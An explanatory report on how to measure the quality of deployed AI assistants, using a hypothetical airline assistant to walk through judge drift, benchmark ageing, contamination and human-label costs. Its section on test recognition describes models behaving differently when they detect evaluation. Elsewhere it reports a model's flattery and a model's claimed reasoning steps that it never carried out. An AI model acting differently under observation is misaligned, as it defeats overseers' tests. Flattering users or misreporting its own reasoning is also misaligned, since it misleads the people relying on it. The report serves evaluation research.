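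During the second round, around February 2, Google also began replacing written summaries of about 225 words with a nine-word line and a list of links. The change probably helped its accuracy score, since a list of links contains hardly any claims that could be false, but it left voters who wanted an explanation worse off.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a test of the right product can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If the airline's test customer is called "Test User 1", the assistant might be either more careful or less careful with refunds than usual.

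Models seem to process tests differently from ordinary prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier would pick out the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. But people often write test prompts in a particular style, and the classifier may have detected only that. A difference in internal activity also may not change the model's answer.

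Developers can look more directly for unrealistic tests by checking how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with real traffic by how often the model Beam did this in each. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to get around the model's safeguards. According to the report, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the comparison can identify an unrealistic test but can't prove that a test is realistic.

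The companies found simpler causes for all three product failures, so this explanation isn't needed for any of them. A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is probably a bigger problem for tests of whether it will misbehave than for tests of whether it knows the refund rules.

The most promising remedy is to build tests from real conversations, like OpenAI's replays, which models classified as tests no more often than they did live traffic. Replays of coding agents are harder to make realistic, because another model has to imitate the tools. At first, a classifier mistook the simulated runs for real ones only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the project's files, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to other data, and the figure rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce.

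Outside researchers can do something similar with public data. OpenAI tested this by replaying about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which users had agreed to share, with five of its models. Its estimates of how often the models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is accurate enough to detect a large difference between two models. But people who share their conversations may avoid sensitive subjects, and the way people use AI has changed since WildChat was collected.

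Replays that use realistic questions can still differ from the live product in other ways. OpenAI found that much of the error in its forecasts, including most of the largest errors, came from these differences. Replays on separate test servers would have missed Claude's misrouted requests, and they would have caught the bug in Claude Code only if they had reproduced the hour-long break. They could have exposed GPT-4o's flattery before its release only if the graders were looking for it. OpenAI's method also generates just one new reply per conversation, so it could miss behavior that develops over several turns.

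OpenAI still relies on deliberately difficult prompts to test for severe failures that are too rare to turn up in replays. A tester who creates the dangerous situation can show that the failure is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it.

### What each approach can reveal

In this table, expert review means that people who know the current rules read a regular sample of live answers without first seeing an automated verdict.

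| Type of error | Fixed benchmark with annotated reasons | Automated metrics on live answers | Expert review of live answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Reliable for the questions in the set, while the reference answers are current | Good if the judge has the right documents, but poor if it reads the same outdated page as the assistant | Reliable for the answers in the sample |
| Right answer with wrong reason | Good if annotators have marked the reasoning | Possible with a specific criterion, but source support can miss it | Good if reviewers check the reason as well as the outcome |
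| Omission | Good if the reference lists everything a complete answer needs | Needs a separate measure of completeness, because checking claims one by one misses it | Good, though reviewers may stop noticing a common omission |
| Flattery | Good, but only if somebody has written a test for it | Poor with user ratings, which can reward it; a judge needs a criterion for it | Fairly good, though reviewers may feel that something is off before they can name it |
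| Serving fault | Possible if the test runs often and on the live system | Good for obvious signs such as stray characters, and better if scores are grouped by server and version | Poor unless the fault is widespread |
| Rare severe error | Can show that a foreseen error is possible, but not how common it is | Best chance of finding one in live use, if a rule or judge can recognise it and checks every answer | Poor, because a small sample will seldom contain one |

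## When a score changes, what has changed?

The faults in ChatGPT and Claude made answers worse, but a live score can also fall when no answer has got worse. Suppose the airline's judge normally passes 91% of live answers, and one week it passes only 85%. The assistant may have changed, customers may be asking harder questions, the judge may have become stricter, or the airline may have changed what it counts as a good answer. Going back to an older version of the assistant helps only if a change in the assistant caused the drop.

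### Four reasons for a falling score

The assistant can change without any action by the airline, as it did for companies that used Claude during the serving faults. It can change even when the model name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after such a change, published test results may describe a different model from the one customers use.

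Customers' questions can lower the average all by themselves. Suppose 80% of the airline's conversations are about baggage, where the assistant is right 95% of the time, and 20% are about refunds, where it is right 75% of the time. Then a week of storms raises the share of refund questions to half:

normal week: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 91%

stormy week: 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 75% = 85%

The assistant is exactly as good at each kind of question as before. Even if its pass rates had risen to 96% and 77%, the average would still have dropped, to 86.5%.

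The airline can correct for this by weighting each topic's score by its normal share of traffic, which gives 91% again in the stormy week. But this works only if the questions within each topic stay equally hard. In a storm, refund questions may involve missed connections and other airlines, so the weighted score could fall too.

A new version of the judge can change scores even if the operator leaves the judge's instructions and the pass mark alone. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), judges picked the best 30% of a set of proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the picks changed. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so any pass mark would either pass or fail almost all of the proposals.

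*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured an evaluator's effect on AI agents that adapt to its verdicts. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. The same experiment in June, with the same dated version of GPT-4o, gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper concludes that only an unannounced update could explain this. That may be right, but a fault in the software around the model could also produce exactly zero every time.

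Finally, the standard can change. If the airline decides in May that every refund answer must state when the money will arrive, an answer that passed in April can fail in May with the same wording.

### How fixed benchmarks age

A fixed benchmark keeps the questions constant, but its scores can still become misleading as the world changes and models learn more.

A fixed benchmark's stored answers go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular tests of factual knowledge. One test still gives China as the world's most populous country, so it marks a model wrong for answering India. Among the questions whose answers can change over time, the share with an outdated answer in July 2025 ranged from 24% to 64%.

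The 64% figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions published in 2019, is hard to believe. It would mean that nearly two-thirds of these answers had reversed in six years. The researchers looked up the current facts with software that was right only about 90% of the time when people checked it, so some of the supposedly outdated answers may still be correct.

The other finding matters more to an operator, because it means that switching to a better-informed model could lower the assistant's score. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. For Llama 2, an older model, the range was 9% to 15%.

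Questions can also leak into training data, which raises scores without improving the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a set of 500 programming problems. Both the problems and their solutions come from public software projects. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the benchmark's fix for one problem exactly. Models from Anthropic and Google also reproduced details of fixes that should not have been in their training data.

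The same audit found flaws in the grading. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model often failed, and judged 59.4% of them so flawed that even the best model or programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Those problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the full set, so a solver who hadn't seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. A higher score might reflect leaked answers rather than skill.

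One way to look for leaks is to hold back some of the questions and compare scores on the two sets. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* does this for the research group's collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the collection and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, its hardest part. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could be chance.

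The last way a benchmark ages is that scores reach the ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when its top models are close to the highest score anyone has reached and their scores are too close together to tell them apart. They measure this with an index from 0 to 1:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

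By their count, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Benchmarks that experts put together were saturated less often. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 were private.

The count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model gets 97% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best gets 93%. Their method treats the test as if it had 20 questions, so R is 0.58 and the index is 0.71, which they class as high saturation. With all 400 questions, R is 2.6 and the index is about 0.001, which is very low. When they recalculated the index using the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly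 changed. The link with age is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

Some of the recent rise in scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath is due to corrections to the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98% in September 2026, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro earlier. Between those two results, in May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June the group corrected or removed 42% of all the problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. If each of those 19 errors had cost a mark, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version.

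Scores near the maximum are less of a problem for the airline than for someone ranking models, because the airline can still use the test set to detect when its assistant gets worse.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a study seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 questions such as whether 17077 is prime, telling the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

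All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, reports a test on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it wasn't. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. The critique concludes that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default answer had changed.

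Scoring against the stored answers also didn't show how the March version reached its conclusions. It listed the primes it needed to divide by, then declared that none divided the number, without doing any of the divisions. An annotator who checked the steps would have failed this reasoning in March, when the score was 97.6%. The airline would make the same mistake if every customer in its refund test were owed money. An assistant that promised everyone a refund would get full marks, and one that learned to refuse some people would appear to have got worse.

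The programming results were misleading for a different reason. On 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the marks, the share that passed was 52% in March and 70% in June. The marks were still a fault, since the instructions asked for code only and the marks could break software that ran the output directly. But an engineer would fix that fault differently from a loss of programming skill.

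A revised version of the study gives stronger evidence of an important change. In one test, the models had to count "happy numbers", which are defined by a property of their digits. Because the answer was a count, it could be any of several numbers. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 83.6% right in March and 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it got 27.0% and 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but the instruction had almost stopped helping. This fits the critique's distinction between what a model can do and what it does with a given prompt, but a company that relied on that prompt would still have had a much worse product.

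The study also shows that many answers can change while the average score changes much less. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4.0% from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5, 27.9% of the answers changed, but the score fell by less than one point.

*RADE* (2026) recommends tracking such changes directly. For every question in a fixed set, the operator records whether the assistant answered, declined, passed the customer to a person or authorized an action, and then calculates:

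outcome change = questions with a different type of outcome after the update ÷ all questions

If 30 of 1,000 questions have a different outcome, the result is 0.03, and somebody should read those 30. The operator also needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between versions, but 2.8% or 7.0% when they ran the same version twice.

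*RADE* acknowledges that the measure misses changes in what an answer says when the type of outcome stays the same. If the assistant still approves the refund but starts citing the flexible-ticket rule, the outcome change is zero. *RADE* also proposes testing each update on a fresh set of questions unlike the usual ones, because a system can stay stable on familiar cases and fail on new ones.

### Telling a worse assistant from a changed judge

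*Who Drifted* sets out a method for deciding whether the assistant or the judge is responsible for a falling score. It starts with ordinary monitoring and adds an anchor set:

1. A cheap judge scores every live answer.
2. A strong judge, which costs eight times as much per answer, scores a random 30% of them. The software uses these scores to correct the cheap judge's. If the strong judge tends to give 0.1 less on the answers both have scored, the estimate for the others goes down by 0.1 as well.
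3. The software keeps a separate estimate for each topic and each criterion. When a simulated fault affected only one topic, a monitor that pooled all the topics never noticed it.
4. After every fifth live answer, the strong judge re-scores one item from an anchor set of 200 answers, which people labelled before monitoring began.

The assistant can't affect the scores in the anchor set, because those answers are already written. If the judge's scores move away from the human labels there, the judge must have changed.

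The software then has to decide how much movement is too much. It treats each re-scored anchor as a bet that the judge has changed, starting with imaginary winnings of 1. For a bet that the judge has become stricter:

new winnings = old winnings × [1 + stake × (usual gap − new gap) ÷ 2]

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the judge usually scores anchors 0.04 higher than people did, but today it scores one 0.16 lower than they did. With a stake of 1, the winnings are multiplied by 1 + (0.04 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 1.10. If the next anchor has a gap of 0.10, they are multiplied by 0.97. If every anchor had the same gap as the first, the winnings would pass 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 live answers.

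The stake can depend only on earlier results, so the software can't raise it after seeing that it has won. If the judge hasn't changed, gains and losses balance out on average, and the chance that the winnings ever reach 100 is at most 1%. With five criteria, the software runs ten bets, one for a stricter judge and one for a more lenient judge on each criterion. The chance that the winnings from any of these bets ever reach 100 by mistake is at most 10%.

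A similar set of bets watches for falls in the live scores. Because a stricter judge lowers the live scores too, the live alarm sometimes goes off first, so the software waits before it blames the assistant:

- If the anchor alarm goes off alone, before the live alarm, or within the next 300 answers after it, the verdict is that the judge has changed.
- If the live alarm goes off and the anchors stay quiet for another 300 answers, the verdict is that the "system" has changed.

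"System" here covers both a worse assistant and harder questions within a topic, because either would lower the live scores without affecting the anchors. The airline would still need to run its fixed benchmark to find out which had happened.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A common way to check for change is to use a significance test, which checks whether a difference is too large to be likely by chance. At the usual 5% level, when nothing has changed, a test gives a false alarm one time in 20. That's acceptable for a single test, but with 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

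A dashboard that tests again after every new score runs hundreds of tests. Each test reuses most of the data from the last, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly than in this calculation, but it keeps growing for as long as the dashboard runs. In *Who Drifted*, when nothing had changed, repeated tests of this kind still raised an alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. The betting method raised one in 3% of runs, because its limit on false alarms covers the whole period, no matter how often anyone checks.

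An older method, with an alarm threshold tuned on unchanged data, also kept false alarms low (8% and 3%), but it detected one of the real judge changes in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second.

### How well the method worked

The paper tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, one of AI assistants' answers and the other of summaries. Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. In one kind of run, a newer Google model replaced the strong judge and gave scores up to about 0.07 higher. In another, the same judge received stricter instructions, which lowered its scores by up to 0.15 on the answers and 0.23 on the summaries.

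| What changed | Correct verdict | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge became more lenient | Judge | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Judge became stricter | Judge | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| Assistant got worse | System | 41 of 60 runs | 56 of 60 runs |
| Nothing | No change | 58 of 60 runs | 58 of 60 runs |

With the lenient judge, the software never wrongly identified the assistant as the cause, but this was almost guaranteed because its live alarm reacts only to falling scores. The stricter judge is a much better test because it lowers scores. The paper's text reports 240 out of 240 for the summaries, but its table contains only 120 such runs. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the assistant had also got worse, yet "judge" still counts as the correct verdict. This is reasonable, because nobody can trust the live scores until the judge is fixed.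 But an operator who stopped investigating there would miss the assistant's decline.

The method is also better at detecting a change in the judge than a decline in the assistant. On the assistant answers, it missed the decline completely in 17 of 60 runs and attributed it to the judge in 2 others.

With too few anchors, the software can blame the assistant when the judge has changed. One of the paper's tests used 50 anchors instead of 200, re-scored one after every 20 live answers, and waited only 50 answers before blaming the assistant. A simulated stricter judge set off the live alarm long before the anchor scores could reveal the change. The software blamed the assistant in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 58 of 60 on the second, so an operator would have rolled back an assistant that had nothing wrong with it. Waiting longer is the easiest protection. With all 200 anchors and the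 real stricter judge, extending the wait from 50 answers to 300 cut the wrong verdicts on the first dataset from 29 to 10 out of 120.

The recommended setup costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every answer:

cost = 0.125 for the cheap judge + 0.30 for the strong judge's sample + 0.20 for the anchors ≈ 0.63

The small difference comes from variation between runs. A cheaper setup costs 0.21 but misses most cases in which the assistant is worse. At the paper's prices, scoring the airline's 20,000 daily conversations would cost about $31 a day with the strong judge, $20 with the recommended setup and $7 with the cheap one. Refund conversations would cost more to judge, because the judge also has to read the policy and the booking. Even so, the $13 a day saved by choosing the cheap setup over the recommended one seems too little to justify the cases it misses.

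### When the judge stays the same but the cases change

Even if a judge stays the same, its scores can move away from human ratings when it is given cases it handles less well. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PromptOps*, using conversations between online shoppers and chatbots that had human ratings from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The judge scored 500 chatbot turns in sequence, and from time to time software rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the human ratings so far. After item 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of turns, for example from low-rated to high-rated ones.

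They compared twelve setups against a judge that kept its original instructions. The table shows results for one setup, which rewrote the scoring rubric for GPT-5.4-nano, on sequences that began with low ratings. The error is the typical distance between the judge's score and the human score.

| Period | Error | Compared with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
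| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| After the next rewrite | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| After the last rewrite | 0.52 | 25% lower |

Just after the change, this judge did worse than it would have without tuning, probably because the rewritten rubric fit the earlier cases too closely. Kleinkop and colleagues say they haven't proved this explanation. By the end, all twelve setups did better than the original instructions, but most didn't regain their earlier advantage. Rewriting the rubric as soon as recent errors grew worked better than rewriting it on a schedule, with an overall error of 0.47 compared with 0.53.

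The experiment assumed ideal conditions, in which the software received an accurate human rating immediately after every turn. An airline would get far fewer ratings, and get them later.

An anchor set can't detect this kind of drift, because the judge would score the old anchors exactly as before even while it misjudged answers to new questions. If those mistakes lowered the live scores, *Who Drifted*'s rule would wrongly attribute the drop to the system. To find the real cause, people have to label recent answers, as Kong and colleagues do at Netflix every week.

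The anchor alarm can also miss two other changes in the judge. It combines all topics, so it may not detect a judge that has become stricter only about refunds. It also tracks the judge's average gap from the human labels, so it could miss a judge that starts giving nearly every answer the same middling score, as Mistral's did. The airline should therefore also measure how often the judge agrees with people on individual anchors, with a separate measurement for refunds.

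### When human standards move

Anchors are useful only while their human labels are correct. Once the airline requires every refund answer to say when the money will arrive, the labels on anchors that leave this out are too high. If the airline updates the judge's instructions but not the labels, the judge will score those anchors below their labels and set off the alarm, even though it is working correctly. If the airline updates neither, the judge will keep applying the old standard without setting off the alarm.

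*Who Drifted* recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time, but an operator has to know that its standard has changed before it knows to do this, and it can't learn that from any automated score. The table shows what an operator would see in each case if it combined several kinds of evidence.

| Cause | Live score | Fixed benchmark that software grades | Anchor set | New human labels on recent answers |
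|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse assistant | Falls | Falls if it covers the fault | No change | Lower than before |
| Harder questions | Falls | No change | No change | Lower than before |
| Stricter judge | Falls | No change | Judge's scores fall | Same as before, but the judge disagrees |
| Unfamiliar cases for the judge | Can rise or fall | No change | No change | The judge disagrees |
| Higher standard | Falls once someone updates the judge | No change until someone updates the answers | Judge's scores fall once someone updates the judge | Lower than before |

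A score can fall because the assistant got worse, the questions got harder, or the reviewers raised their standard. The first two look the same if the benchmark doesn't cover what the assistant now gets wrong. A higher standard can look like either until somebody asks the reviewers what they are now marking down.

When the airline deliberately changes its grading rules, it can still compare new scores with old ones if it grades one batch of old answers under both sets of rules. If 91% pass under the old rules and 84% under the new ones, the rule change accounts for seven points of any drop from the old scores to the new. That figure holds only for answers like those in the batch, so the airline would need to measure it separately for refunds and baggage.

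## How many human labels a trustworthy estimate needs, and what they cost

Human labels can help show whether the assistant, the judge or the standard has changed, but they are often the most expensive part of an evaluation. A fixed benchmark needs most of its labels at the start, when people write the answers and reasons, while live monitoring needs new ones for as long as the assistant runs.

### What a label costs

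The price depends mostly on who does the labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of about 8 cents for each TikTok comment a crowd worker checked for hate speech. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers make 3,069 assessments of AI-written legal work. Some lawyers worked unpaid, but the researchers value the 242 hours of work at $48,500, or about $16 per assessment.

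Cheap labels can end up costing more than expensive ones if many are unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), labels from crowd workers cost $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers kept only some workers' answers, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 usable examples. Labels from carefully recruited students cost $69 per 100.

Labelling time also depends on the type of question. The lawyers typically took 4.7 minutes to score a document against detailed criteria, and 1.9 minutes to say which of two documents was better. Their comparisons also matched the intended order of quality more closely than their scores did, although the lawyers may partly have been rewarding length. An airline could use comparisons to choose between two versions of its assistant, but not to measure a failure rate, because the better answer to a refund question may still be wrong.

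Adding reasons to labels takes extra time. Crowd workers in *ER-Test* (2022) needed 141 seconds on average to label an item, and 263 seconds to label it and mark the reasons. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose between two replies and later explained their choices aloud while watching a replay of their work. These explanations took more effort to collect than records of how the annotators used the interface, but they were more useful for predicting the annotators' other choices. Difficult documents can take much longer. DeYoung and colleagues hired medical professionals, who spent an average of 31 minutes marking the evidence in each document, at a cost of $13 per document.

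Suppose the airline's policy experts cost $60 an hour and each need four minutes to label a refund conversation. If two experts read each answer, a label costs $8, and 300 labels cost $2,400. If writing a reason takes each expert another four minutes, reasons for all 300 answers double the cost to $4,800. Writing reasons only for failures, as at Netflix, would add $264 if 33 answers fail. That's good value, as long as the experts also fail answers that give the right refund for the wrong reason.

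### Judging and upkeep

Automated judges vary even more in price. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports costs from $0.013 to $4.11 for 1,000 checks of one answer against one criterion. At those prices, checking 10,000 of the airline's answers against five criteria would cost between 65 cents and $206. Long answers cost more to judge. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), the judge cost 27 cents per research report.

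Labels from the most expensive models can cost nearly as much as labels from crowd workers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that a top commercial model costs 36 cents per example, compared with 41 pence for three crowd workers. Running a model on the researchers' own computers would cost at most a quarter of a cent per example.

The cost of continual judging also adds up. If the airline checked all 20,000 daily conversations against five criteria at the highest price above, it would pay $411 a day, or about $150,000 a year. Three hundred expert labels a week would cost about $125,000 a year. A judge at 37 cents per 1,000 checks would reduce the yearly cost of judging to about $13,500.

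A fixed benchmark costs more at first and less later. *PLawBench* (2026) took legal experts an average of three hours per question. If the airline's questions took one hour each, as Krumdick and colleagues' did, 1,000 of them would cost $60,000, the same as 25 weeks of live labels. Software could then grade many of the answers for almost nothing. If policy changes meant rewriting a fifth of the questions each year, that would add $12,000 a year.

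That saving disappears if experts have to read every new answer. *EuroExec* (2026) uses expert judgment to assess models on executives' decisions. It warns that adding newer models gradually becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the original experts are no longer available.

### Correcting the judge's score

An operator can combine a few human labels with many cheap scores from an automated judge. Suppose the judge marks 12% of 10,000 live answers as failures, and people label a random 300 of the 10,000 without seeing the judge's verdicts.

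| | People fail the answer | People pass the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge fails it** | 21 (7%) | 15 (5%) | 36 (12%) |
| **Judge passes it** | 12 (4%) | 252 (84%) | 264 (88%) |
| **Total** | 33 (11%) | 267 (89%) | 300 (100%) |

*Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's average and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts:

corrected failure rate = 12% + (11% − 12%) = 11%

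Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula based on the judge's error rates. The judge catches 21 of the 33 failures (63.6%) and wrongly fails 15 of the 267 good answers (5.6%), so:

corrected failure rate = (judge's failure rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.12 − 0.056) ÷ (0.636 − 0.056) = 0.11

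The 300 human labels alone also give 11%. All three estimates agree because the judge marks exactly 12% of answers as bad in both the sample and the full set. If it had marked 14% of the full set as bad, the sample would probably contain a smaller share of bad answers than the full set. Prediction-powered inference would then give 13%, and the error-rate formula would give 14.4%.

### How much precision the judge adds

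The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically varies from one random sample to another. For the 300 human labels alone, it is:

√(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 300) = 1.8 percentage points

Plain prediction-powered inference has two sources of error, the judge's average and the human-minus-judge difference:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 10,000 + (0.09 − 0.01²) ÷ 300) = 1.8 percentage points

The judge's average is very precise because it comes from 10,000 answers. But people and the judge disagree on 9% of answers, almost as many as the 11% that people mark as failures. Estimating the difference between the judge's average and the human failure rate is therefore nearly as hard as estimating the human failure rate directly.

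The operator can do better by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = human rate in the sample + weight × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts move together. Their covariance is 0.07 − 0.11 × 0.12 = 0.0568, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The best weight is:

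0.0568 ÷ [0.1056 × (1 + 300 ÷ 10,000)] = 0.52

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | 11% | 1.8 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 11% | 1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 11% | 1.5 points |
| Error-rate formula | 11% | 2.7 points |

With the best weight, the airline would need about 210 labels instead of 300 to reach the original precision of 1.8 points. The 90 labels saved would have cost $720 at $8 each, which is more than the judge would cost even at the highest price above.

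The error-rate formula gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. It estimates the catch rate from only 33 failures and then divides by 0.58, which magnifies the errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the formula is always less precise than prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbots, and none made the formula more precise than human labels alone. On an easier set of comparisons, even a small judge model made it more precise than human labels alone.

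### Reusing old labels

The error-rate formula can stay accurate when the assistant's failure rate changes. Suppose a storm raises the true failure rate to 20%, while the judge still catches 63.6% of failures and wrongly fails 5.6% of good answers. The judge now fails 17.2% of all answers. With the old 300 labels, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of 16.2%, while the error-rate formula gives the correct 20%.

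This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Storm questions may be harder to judge, in which case the airline needs new labels for either method.

The same problem arises when an operator compares two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether one set of judge error rates could be used for both. On biology questions, each of two judges was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Sharing the error rates produced a confident result in favor of the worse model. An airline that replaces its assistant should therefore label answers from both versions, even though reusing the old labels would be cheaper.

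### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half if the judge agrees with human verdicts no more often than the assistant answers correctly. This holds even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers.

The proof first shows that no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The possible saving then depends on ρ, the correlation between human and judge verdicts:

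labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

In the airline example, ρ² = 0.0568² ÷ (0.0979 × 0.1056) = 0.31, where 0.0979 is the variance of the human verdicts. Using the judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 31%.

The rest of the proof shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the assistant. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and a judge fails all of them along with an equal number of right answers. The judge is then right 90% of the time, the same as the assistant, and ρ² is 0.44. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

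The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Every answer is either right or wrong, and the human label is the truth.
- People label a random sample, and the judge's scores on the other answers come from the same kind of traffic.
- The method is unbiased and does not use a model of how the judge's errors depend on the question.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the assistant is right.

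The airline's judge narrowly fails the last condition, since it agrees with people on 91% of answers and the assistant is right on 89%. Under a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes *e* times as many errors as the assistant can make each human label worth at most 2 ÷ *e* labels. Here, that limit is 2 ÷ (9 ÷ 11), or about 2.4. The judge's actual correlation allows only 1.45, so being slightly more accurate than the assistant doesn't guarantee a large saving.

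Dorner, Nastl and Hardt also used existing data to calculate the largest factor by which model judges could reduce the number of human labels needed. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, three judges used their own answers as the answer key, and the factor stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was also below two when GPT-4 judged conversations that experts had compared. Using a judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, which slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge. These are old models, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models an operator uses.

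### Ways around the limit

The most promising way is to make the judge more accurate than the assistant, for instance by giving it the booking record and current policies. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a formula for planning how many labels this would save:

labels needed = (1 − ρ²) ÷ (1 ÷ target − ρ² ÷ judged answers)

The target is the number of labels that would give the desired precision without a judge. With a target of 200, 2,000 judged answers and a ρ² of 0.70, the operator needs 65 labels. Judging more answers cannot reduce this below 60. The operator has to estimate ρ² from a pilot sample, and an estimate that is too high will leave it with too few labels.

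Another way is to risk some bias in exchange for a less variable estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and use the human labels to rule out implausible error rates. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The method could be worth using, but it still needs human labels.

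Each added judge helps less than an independent one would, because judges make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) also found a value of about two by a similar measure. Most of these tests concerned whether one sentence follows from another, so the exact number may differ for refunds.

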